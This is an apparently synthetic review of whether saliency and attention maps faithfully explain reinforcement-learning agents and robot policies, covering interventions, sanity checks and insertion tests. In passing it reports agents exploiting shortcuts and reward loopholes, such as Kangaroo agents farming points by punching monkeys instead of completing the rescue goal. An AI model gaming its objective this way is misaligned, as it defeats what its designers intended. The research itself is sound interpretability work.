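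The Sparse module doesn't seem to lower scores. Its apparent gains are less certain, since scores varied enormously (the standard deviation in Space Invaders was 13,230). The Dense version lowered scores a lot in most games.

The Sparse version is near chance in four of the five games with gaze data, and the Dense version is below chance in Space Invaders. These numbers don't support Nikulin and colleagues' description of the maps as a close match to human attention. They also tested two earlier attention designs, and none of the four was best overall.

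### Why agreement with human gaze is not faithfulness

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tracked how closely agents' maps matched human gaze during training, in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. Their agents had no attention layer, so "machine attention" here means a blur map. They trained a separate network on Atari-HEAD to predict where a person would look, which let them compare maps on frames that no person had played. Across six games, the average correlation between the agents' maps and predicted gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after it. Within each game, agreement and score rose together, with an average correlation of 0.81.

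So agents that play better have more human-like maps, at least in these games, but a more human-like map doesn't necessarily describe its agent more accurately. If a Pong agent relied on the opponent's paddle while human players watched the ball, a map that wrongly marked the ball would match human gaze better than one that correctly marked the paddle.

Guo and colleagues reported a real case of this kind when they trained Breakout agents with a discount factor of 0.9999, which gives distant rewards almost full weight. The maps were strongest on the display of remaining lives, where people rarely look because they can remember the number. This disagreement between the maps and human gaze may well have reflected a real difference between the agents and people.

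Agreement can also arise without learning. Untrained networks produced the correlation of 0.17, probably because both they and people respond to conspicuous shapes. Nor does agreement show that a decision is good. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were more human-like than usual just before the agent lost a life. In one example, the map and the gaze model both marked the ghost, and the agent ran into it.

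Gaze is an incomplete record even of human attention, since people can use things they are not looking at. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that no true label exists for this covert attention. Some developers also train agents to match human attention, as *AEGIS* (2025) does with the attention layer of a driving agent. When an agent is trained this way, its agreement with human attention shows that the training worked but isn't independent evidence of what the agent relies on.

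### Soft weights and hard selection

The layers described so far use soft weights, which dim a location without removing it. In the earlier example, the four locations had weights of 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. If one entry of the value is 0.1 at the first location and 5 at the last, the first adds 0.081 to the answer and the last adds 0.2, so the brightest location contributes less than half as much as one of the dimmest. In Free-Lunch Saliency, the decision layers can also restore a dimmed feature by multiplying it by a large number.

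Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, used hard selection instead. Their agent cuts each 96-by-96-pixel frame into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels. For each patch, a softmax divides a total weight of one among all the patches, and the agent selects the ten patches that receive the most weight overall. The controller, a memory network with 16 neurons, receives only the coordinates of these ten patches, not their pixels. Picking the top ten blocks the gradients that ordinary training needs, so the researchers trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants and favours the ones that score best.

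Tang and colleagues' agent had only 3,667 parameters, but it averaged 914 in a car-racing game that counts as solved at 900. When they changed the colours of the road and grass, it still averaged 866, while a conventional agent fell from 865 to 505.

With hard selection, unlike soft weights, a change to an unselected patch cannot affect the current action unless it changes which patches win or their order. That exception matters because all 529 patches vote on the selection. One experiment replaced the grass with random noise and trained new agents. The ten selected patches then landed only on the noise, yet the agents averaged a score of 577. They must have been getting some information about the road, probably because the winning patches showed where the road was not. Someone reading the map would wrongly conclude that the agents ignored the road.

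A selected patch may also matter for an unexpected reason. In a game of dodging fireballs, the agent often selected the portrait at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that the portrait served as a fixed point for judging distances. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the agent acts sensibly. When they added a fake lane beside the real one in a driving game, the agent crossed over and drove on it.

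*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) keeps the hard selection but replaces the square patches with proto-objects. Each proto-object carries more information than a patch, and there are fewer of them to choose from.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in natural language processing had the same debate about attention in models that process text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. They tested this mainly on networks that process a text in both directions before the attention layer weights the words.

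Neither expectation held reliably. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged about 0.37, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. One network gave a review a score of 0.01, meaning negative, with a high weight on "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the score at 0.01. They suspect this happens because the early layers mix information from the whole text into the representation of each word. In simpler networks without this mixing, the same correlation was about 0.65.

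Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the alternative weights were artificial, because Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation among several. They said some of the tasks were poor tests, since making all the weights equal barely reduced accuracy on news articles.

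They then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked on several tasks, which supports the view that attention weights don't explain predictions. But the new weights were less useful for guiding a simpler network. On film reviews, that network reached an accuracy score (F1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new ones.

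The reply shows that attention weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but this does not show what a particular network relied on. The objection stands on that narrower question, and Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advise caution to anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone with that aim would use attention when saliency methods exist for the purpose.

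The objection also applies to Atari agents whose early layers mix locations. The cut-off test by Mott and colleagues doesn't answer it, because the test kept the largest weights and so could not show whether quite different weights would have produced the same actions. The objection is weaker against hard selection, which Jain and Wallace single out as promising because the selected inputs are responsible for the output by construction. The noise experiment gives a reason to qualify this claim when the unselected inputs help to make the selection.

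### Attention maps of robots

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They are far larger than Atari agents and often learn from demonstrations rather than rewards. They also have many attention layers, each with many heads, so researchers have to choose which weights to show. *AimBot* (2025) shows the eleventh head of the first layer. *World-to-Wrist* (2026) averages all 32 heads of the last layer of its language model. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) averages over heads, layers and the ten internal passes in which the network refines its planned movements. It then subtracts the average map of 100 reference frames and keeps only the positive values, which would remove any region that always received the same high weight.

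Researchers often interpret these maps by eye. *WorldGuide* (2026) says that low weights on the background demonstrate "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". Showing this would require changing the background and measuring whether the robot still succeeds. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) more cautiously calls its maps qualitative evidence of where the policies attend.

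Interventions have given less support for reading attention as an explanation. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object within reach. In simulation, four policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and two of them did much the same on physical robots. A simple classifier could identify the new target from the network's internal activity, so the new instruction had reached the network. But the attention from the word for the new target could stay on the original object. Under the usual instruction, a map like this would seem to show that the robot was following the instruction.

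In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked a policy's attention to either the image or the text while it generated movements. On a set of object-handling tasks, blocking attention to the image cut the success rate of a policy called π0.5 from 99.5% to zero, while blocking attention to the text left it at 98%. For another policy, OpenVLA, blocking the text reduced success from 74% to zero, and blocking the image reduced it to 32.5%. These tests show whether each policy needs the image, the text or both while it generates movements, but not which part of the image it needs.

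An attention map also may not show a change inside the network. *STAR* (2026) describes a method that alters a robot policy's internal activity while the policy runs, and compares attention maps with and without the alteration on the same input. The maps looked alike, and the share of attention on the task object stayed nearly the same.

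## When a saliency map suggests that an agent relies on something, is it true?

Greydanus and colleagues designed their blur maps to find out how strong agents win. They made saliency videos of three episodes of play, each 2,000 frames long, and looked for strategies that stood out. Later researchers tested interpretations like theirs by changing the game and observing how agents responded.

### What the blur maps seemed to show

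The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching ordinary video, the researchers thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But while the ball was approaching, the saliency maps were bright on the agent's own paddle and almost nowhere else, not even on the ball. After the kill shot, they were bright only around the ball. From these maps, the researchers concluded instead that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that nearly always won a point, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent.

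They explained the ball's dimness on the saliency map by its predictable path, which the agent would hardly need to check. But the path is just as predictable after the kill shot, when the ball was bright. The ball might instead be dim because the agent relies on its memory, which the blur doesn't change. Moving the ball in mid-flight would help distinguish the two explanations. An agent playing a fixed series of moves would continue the series, while an agent following the ball would adjust within a few frames.

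The conclusion about overfitting has some independent support. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) describes DQN agents that learned a similar kill shot and cites earlier work in which a small change to the opponent's play could completely confuse such an agent.

In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall, so that the ball bounces above the wall and knocks out many bricks. Greydanus and colleagues expected the maps to mark possible tunnel sites from early in the game. Instead, the critic's map was fairly blank at first. Twenty frames later it was bright on the far left of the wall, and stayed bright for the next 70 frames. They took this to mean that the agent switches into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

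The Ms. Pac-Man agent played worse than people do, and the researchers used the maps to look for the reason. For several partly trained agents, the maps highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts or Pac-Man. Corridors change appearance as Pac-Man eats the dots in them, so the researchers suggested that the agents were using the corridors to track Pac-Man's position, and that they ran into ghosts because they weren't tracking the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received a reward of zero instead of a penalty when a ghost caught it.

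That was a useful lead, but it may not be the whole explanation. Even without a penalty, getting caught eventually ends the game, so the agent loses later rewards. Retraining the agent with a penalty for getting caught would show whether the missing penalty was the problem.

### A cue planted on purpose

Nobody knew in advance what these agents relied on, so the readings could not be checked against a known answer. Greydanus and colleagues also built agents that had a known reason to use a particular cue. They took a strong expert agent for each of three games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders) and encoded its preferred action as a pattern of hint pixels at the top of every frame. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's action, which an agent could do by reading the hint alone. A control group saw random hint pixels, so those agents had to use the game itself.

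After 3 million frames of training, all the agents scored at least as high as the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps of the two groups differed clearly in all three games. For the agents with genuine hints, the maps highlighted the hint pixels, though in some frames they also highlighted the ball.

This is good evidence that a blur map can find a cue that matters. The control group also guards against one kind of false alarm, since a method that highlighted any unusual pixels would have marked the random hints too. But the planted cue was easy to find because it stood apart from every other object, always appeared in the same place and revealed the right action by itself. A bright spot there would make anybody suspicious, whereas the shortcuts that agents find on their own often involve objects that a good player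 would also watch.

### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited the main methods for making saliency maps of agents, and found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers treated the bright areas as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Eight of the 46 came from Greydanus and colleagues' interpretations of maps for Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, and none of those eight had such evidence.

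The three tests were simple. In Seaquest, where the player's submarine must surface for air, generated images suggested that an agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. The researchers ran several more games and found that suffocation was its main cause of death. Another team suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they put an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and continued its trained moves. The same team turned the triangular formation of aliens in Space Invaders upside down, and their agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the aliens. The tests supported all three interpretations, so maps can prompt correct guesses, but three cases are weak evidence about the other 43.

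Some of the claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent in the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance", because its saliency map shifted from the cars to the mileage display shortly before it reached its goal. Another was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is unclear what observation could show that the first agent was not celebrating or that the second had not misunderstood.

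Atrey and colleagues attribute this partly to the assumptions viewers make. People learn a video game by sorting its objects into kinds and working out how they affect each other. When they see a bright paddle on a saliency map, they tend to assume that the network has a concept of a paddle and uses it as they would. They can then come up with an explanation for almost any pattern, such as the ball being dim before the kill shot and bright after it.

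To make readings testable, the paper proposes a standard form:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For Breakout, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards that tunnel. Stating the claim this way lets us predict what should happen if someone moves the tunnel.

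The paper also sorts interventions by what they change. A distortion changes pixels without changing the state of the game, as most saliency methods do when they blur or recolour a patch. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game state but leaves the concept of interest intact, for example by reflecting the screen left to right. A fat-hand intervention changes both the game state and the concept, for example by moving the player when the concept is the player's distance from an enemy. Whether a change preserves semantics depends on the hypothesis. Shifting the Breakout bricks sideways, for example, preserves the tunnel but alters its distance from the paddle.

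Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a set of Atari games rebuilt so that experimenters can set every part of the game state. They trained one actor-critic agent for Breakout and one for Amidar. They then changed the game state and made gradient, blur and object saliency maps for each changed state. They measured an object's saliency as the map's average brightness in a box around the object.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

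If the agent recognised tunnels in general, a tunnel should stay bright on the saliency map wherever it appears. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways by varying amounts, and the tunnel became dimmer when they shifted it left and brighter when they shifted it right. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel could have explained this. To check, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and in another test they mirrored the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks. The original pattern did not reappear around the tunnel in either case.

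A person would see the mirror image as the same situation, but the network's response depended on where things were on the screen. The brightness in the original frame was therefore not evidence that the network could recognise tunnels in general.

However, the experiment measured the saliency maps, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that always tunnels on the same side could aim well at that tunnel without recognising one on the other side. The test also depends on the assumption that a concept the agent has learned should make the map equally bright wherever it appears. An agent could recognise every tunnel but respond less to one that the ball would not reach soon.

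### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player has to cover every passage on a board while avoiding enemies. The maps nearly always highlighted the player, as expected, but they often highlighted the displayed score just as strongly. Since the game is deterministic, the agent could tell from the score how far it had got along a memorised route. The hypothesis was that the agent used the score as a guide to the board and so followed similar paths in each game.

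The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 at similar intervals.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

They ran 50 samples and followed the first 1,000 time steps. The agent played worse by varying amounts, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score display changed over time almost as it did in a normal game.

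They correlated the change in reward with the change in brightness. For object maps, the correlations ranged from 0.041 with the fixed score to 0.274 with the repeated resets. For blur maps, they were slightly negative, between −0.10 and −0.02. The reported correlations for gradient maps were between 0.26 and 0.29. Even a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

According to the paper's text, the object-map correlations were insignificant for all but one intervention, but its table shows they were significant for all but one, the fixed score. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since even a weak correlation over 1,000 time steps can easily be significant. Part of the correlation may also come from how the researchers handled agents that died early. They kept the agent's last reward and set the brightness to zero for the remaining steps, which would tend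 to make low reward and low brightness occur together.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that the maps do not determine how the agent will behave. But changing the score changed how well the agent played, so the agent did rely on the score, as the maps suggested, though they could not show how. The agent might have been using the score to find its place on the board, or unfamiliar digits might have disrupted its play. Recording the agent's paths under each altered score would test the hypothesis more directly than measuring its total reward does.

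### Moving the enemies in Amidar

In the videos for the last case study, enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. The researchers recorded the distance and brightness of each of the five enemies over 1,000 frames of normal play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away and measured the brightness again. In the table, a negative correlation means that closer enemies were brighter.

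| Enemy | Object map, normal play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, normal play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.030 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The paper prints −0.298 for enemy 2 in the first column, but the p-value of 0.35 beside it fits −0.030, so this is almost certainly a misprint.)

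In normal play, the object maps fit the impression only for enemy 4. For the blur maps, all five correlations are negative and statistically significant, so the impression had some basis, although the paper describes the plots as showing no substantial correlation. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship disappeared for all but enemy 1. Most of the pattern in normal play may therefore have come from something that varies with distance, such as where on the board the encounters took place. The evidence is weaker for enemies 2 to 5, because they were salient less often and provided fewer samples.

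These results are evidence against the idea that an enemy's distance from the player determines its brightness on the saliency map, but they do not show that the agent ignores enemies. The researchers measured distance as the number of pixels across plus the number down, ignoring the passages. An enemy ten pixels away in another passage may be less dangerous than one much further along the player's own passage.

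Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps as an exploratory tool for suggesting hypotheses, not as an explanatory one. Their study covers only one agent for each of two games, so it can't show how often readings of these maps fail in general. It does show that careful viewers can be wrong about patterns that look obvious.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found the best-known shortcut in Pong using agents whose decision process people can read directly. Software lists the objects on the screen and their positions, then calculates relations such as the vertical distance between two objects. A decision tree uses these numbers to choose the action. In one Pong state, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, which suggested that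 the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

The opponent's paddle indicates the ball's height because the opponent follows the ball closely. Across 100,000 frames of play by a random agent, the correlation between the heights of the paddle and the ball was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be a more reliable guide to the ball's height than the ball itself.

Delfosse and colleagues then checked whether ordinary neural-network agents had the same weakness. The agents' saliency maps looked sensible, marking the ball and both paddles. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible and let it keep playing, the scores of both the readable and the ordinary agents fell to about the level of random play.

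They could also repair the readable agents by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training new agents. The new agents played well against the invisible opponent and averaged 17.5 points in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that could use the opponent. The shortcut was therefore unnecessary for playing the normal game well.

The ordinary agents never trained with an invisible opponent, so the unfamiliar screen alone might have made them play worse. The version of Pong with the still opponent is a better test because everything stays visible, and it should also be easier for an agent that tracks the ball. The table gives Blüml and colleagues' results for six types of agent, as the agent's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21.

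| Agent | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA, which uses a more complex network, barely changed, and the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap. At least in Pong, IMPALA seems to have mostly avoided this shortcut, although Blüml and colleagues say that agents rely on shortcuts regardless of the algorithm.

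Other groups found signs of the same weakness. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared training against an opponent that always tracks the ball with training against one that moves at random while the ball is travelling away from it. The agent found the second opponent surprisingly hard and could not score above 15 points after 10,000 rounds of training. The paper suggested that agents trained against the first opponent use its paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reported finding the same flaw in a small network that receives the positions of the paddles and ball as numbers, so the flaw is not limited to agents that learn from pixels.

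The saliency maps marked the opponent's paddle, and the agents did rely on it. The mistake was to assume that the agents used the two paddles and the ball as a person would. A map has one brightness value for each place on the screen, so it cannot show that an agent is using one object's height in place of another's. Delfosse and colleagues say that their results call into question both the faithfulness and the granularity of such maps. The evidence that the maps lack granularity is stronger. They may even have been correct to highlight the ball, since an agent that gets the ball's height from the opponent's paddle could still need the ball itself to time its return.

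### Other altered games

The still opponent comes from a collection of altered Atari games that began with *HackAtari* (2024), which offered 50 variations on 16 games. The collection has since grown to more than 224 variations on over 33 games. The software makes each change by overwriting values in the game's memory, and the game then draws the new screen itself.

Some of the variations separate properties that a saliency map doesn't distinguish, such as an object's shade and its position. In Breakout, a PPO agent scored 391 in the normal game and 413 when all the bricks were red, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red. A map that marked the ball would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the agent depended on the ball's usual shade as well as its position.

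Other variations show that an agent can depend on exact screen position, as in the Breakout tunnel experiment. When the experimenters shifted the protective shields in Space Invaders by one pixel, a DQN agent's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314. A three-pixel shift, which a person might not notice, reduced it to 475. The PPO agent was much less sensitive, scoring 1,406 in the normal game, 1,533 after the one-pixel shift and 1,158 after the three-pixel shift.

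Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people to check that the altered games were not simply harder. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People did better on the altered version than on the original in 13 games and worse in two. One of the two was Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze. The researchers suspect that players did worse there because they were tired or had fitted their strategies too closely to the first maze.

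A lower score does not always reveal which feature an agent relied on. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but agents learn to stay near the bottom and punch monkeys for points. When a variation of the game removes the danger from monkeys and coconuts, the PPO agent's score falls from 13,525 to 0. This suggests that the agent never learned to rescue the joey. But the change also removes the agent's main source of points, so the drop is weak evidence of what the agent was using on the screen, and finding that out would require a smaller change.

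### Blinding a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws

The strongest support for using saliency maps to infer what an agent relies on comes from Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained an actor-critic agent on CoinRun, a game where the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the end of each level. The game generates a new layout for every level, and the fully trained agent failed only about one level in 200.

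Instead of scoring pixels, they scored the activity of a layer inside the network, the third of five image-processing layers. Their method, called integrated gradients, improves on the ordinary gradient. If A(x) is the layer's activity for a frame x, and F turns this activity into the critic's estimate, the scores are

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

The integral averages the gradient as the activity rises from zero to its actual level. For the white alien that an ordinary gradient map missed, the integrated gradient adds up the slope from black to white and gives 3, the full effect on the Q-value. The scores for a frame always add up to F(A(x)) − F(0), the difference between the critic's estimate for that frame and its estimate when the layer's activity is zero. A positive score means that the activity raises the critic's estimate, and a negative score means that it lowers it.

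The layer has 32 channels, and each responds to some visual pattern wherever it appears. A second technique grouped the scores into a few combinations of channels, and the researchers looked at the image patches that activated each combination most. One combination responded to buzzsaws, another to coins and another to enemies moving left.

Hilton and colleagues then tested these labels. If a combination of channels really is how the agent detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its other abilities alone. They wrote the combination as a list of 32 numbers, v, and multiplied the next layer's weights by

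P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged, and the second term removes the part of the activity that points along v. The next layer therefore receives everything except the buzzsaw signal. The researchers tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it hit when it failed.

| Agent | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other or several causes |
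|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The buzzsaw edit made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had hardly any other effect. The other edit was slightly less selective, as it also raised failures at enemies moving right from 0.12% to 0.97%. The researchers point out that enemies can turn round, which may explain the increase. The prediction was specific and could easily have been wrong, and the failures at other hazards served as a control.

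But the attribution had found only one of the causes of the agent's behaviour. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible instead of editing the agent, the original agent failed at buzzsaws in 32.20% of levels, far more than the edited agent did. The edited agent must therefore have had some other way to detect buzzsaws. Further editing could not make it more than about 50% blind to them without damaging its other abilities.

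The variety of the levels may have helped. The researchers also trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of the researchers judged how many of each agent's features made sense. On average, they judged 20% of the features interpretable with 100 training levels and 84% with 100,000, though they could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. With few levels, an agent can memorise the route and use whatever happens to be in the background. The researchers call the idea that variety produces interpretable features "highly unproven". If it is right, Atari games are poorly suited to saliency maps, because so much of the screen is the same every time.

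### Errors in the map and errors in the reading

A wrong interpretation of a saliency map can come from the map or from the reader. If the map highlights an object but changing that object in the game doesn't affect the agent's output, the map was misleading. If the output does change, but not in the way the reader predicted, the map correctly showed that the object mattered and the reader misunderstood why. The misinterpretations involving the Amidar score and the opponent's paddle in Pong were of this second kind. Tests of the map itself, such as randomising the network's weights, would not have caught them.

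Perturbation methods create unnatural inputs, which can cause errors in a saliency map. Hilton and colleagues suspect that their CoinRun network recognises objects by small arrangements of pixels, a method that works well on screens from the game but gives unpredictable results on other images. Blurring a patch could destroy one of these arrangements or accidentally create one, and the map would mark the patch for that reason alone.

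An accurate attribution can still mislead a viewer when features are correlated. In CoinRun, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. Hilton and colleagues point out that the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. In normal levels both networks produce the same estimate. But a faithful map of the second network would give the wall a negative score, and a viewer might conclude that the agent tries to avoid long walls. Their best guess is that the same effect explains why some buzzsaws in their own maps had positive scores right next to negative ones.

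The coin is easy to misread for the same reason. The maps mark it as raising the critic's estimate of future reward, but that doesn't mean the agent is trying to reach it. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, agents that had always found it at the end of the level generally ran past it. The critic's estimate can rise because a coin usually means the end is near, even if the actor is only heading for the end.

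## How can a saliency map itself be tested?

A saliency map should describe one particular trained network. Replacing the network's weights with random numbers erases everything it learned, so a map that reflected that learning should look quite different afterwards. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found that some popular methods failed it.

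### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on image classifiers, not agents. They randomised the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and made a new map of the same picture after each step. The gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation, a variant that drops negative values as it works backwards through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

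In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The gradient maps again changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit.

Integrated gradients, the method behind the CoinRun maps, gave a mixed result. After several layers had random weights, the map for a picture of a bird still showed the bird, but its positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. The method multiplies a gradient by the picture's pixel values, so the picture stays visible in the map regardless of the weights. The effect is strongest for pictures that are mostly black, like many Atari screens.

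The choice of pictures also affects the result. When a picture contains a single object, a good map and a worthless one may both mark it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests. It marked the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those of an untrained network.

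Passing the check is only weak evidence for a method, since a map can change with the weights and be wrong both times.

Huber and colleagues ran the check on DQN agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They compared five perturbation methods (the sliding block, blurring, SARFA, RISE and LIME) on 1,000 states per game. Most of the maps changed about as much as the best gradient maps had for image classifiers.

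The blur maps changed little when only the output layer's weights were randomized. This is a serious fault, because the output layer turns the network's internal activity into Q-values. Using black circles instead of blurred ones hardly helped, but scoring only the chosen action's Q-value made the maps depend far more on the output layer. The original formula adds up the squared changes in Q-value for all actions. This total may stay high because a patch that strongly disturbs the network's internal activity will probably change some Q-values a lot, whatever the output weights are.

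### Insertion and deletion curves

If a map is right, the pixels with the highest scores should affect the output most. *RISE* (2018), the paper that introduced the random-mask method, proposed two tests of this. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each step. With a good map, the output should fall quickly, giving a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from a covered or blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order. Here a good map should make the output rise quickly, giving a large area.

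Suppose a Breakout screen has four parts, and the agent's Q-value is 0 when all four are covered. Uncovering the ball adds 0.6, the paddle 0.3, the bricks 0.1 and the score display nothing. Saliency map A ranks the parts in that order, and map B ranks them in reverse.

| Test | Start | 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts | 4 parts | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, map A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
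| Insertion, map B | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Deletion, map A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Deletion, map B | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.75 |

Each area is measured under straight lines joining the points, with each step a quarter wide. Random orders would give an average area of 0.5. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives an example from image classification, where a deletion area of 0.27 means that roughly 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier completely stops recognizing an albatross in the picture.

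Results for real networks are less clear than in this example, because the networks also respond to whatever covers the missing pixels. In one comparison in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), a random mask had a deletion score of 0.13. Two established methods scored 0.10 and 0.08, and the paper's own method scored 0.13 or 0.21 depending on its settings, so the scores barely distinguished the maps from noise. Insertion on a grey background separated them better, with 0.13 for the random mask and between 0.30 and 0.92 for the others. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) reports that such measures were unreliable for the model it examined, and advises using several of them.

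### Which method did best on Atari agents?

Huber and colleagues used only the insertion test, because deletion is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. They uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the input, and ran four versions of the test. The covered pixels were either black or random noise, and the output measured was either the chosen action's Q-value, as a measure of how good the position is, or its advantage, estimated as its Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions.

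They first tried 4,918 combinations of settings. For each method, they kept the best combination that could produce a map in about three seconds. The table gives the average area under the insertion curve with black covering. For LIME, the table shows results with SLIC, one of the three segmentation methods they tried.

| Game and output | Block | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
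| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
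| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

SARFA did best on the advantage in every game except Breakout. This fits its purpose of isolating the choice of action. For the Q-value, LIME did best in two games and the sliding block did best in the other two, Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, where the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues were barely better than random maps.

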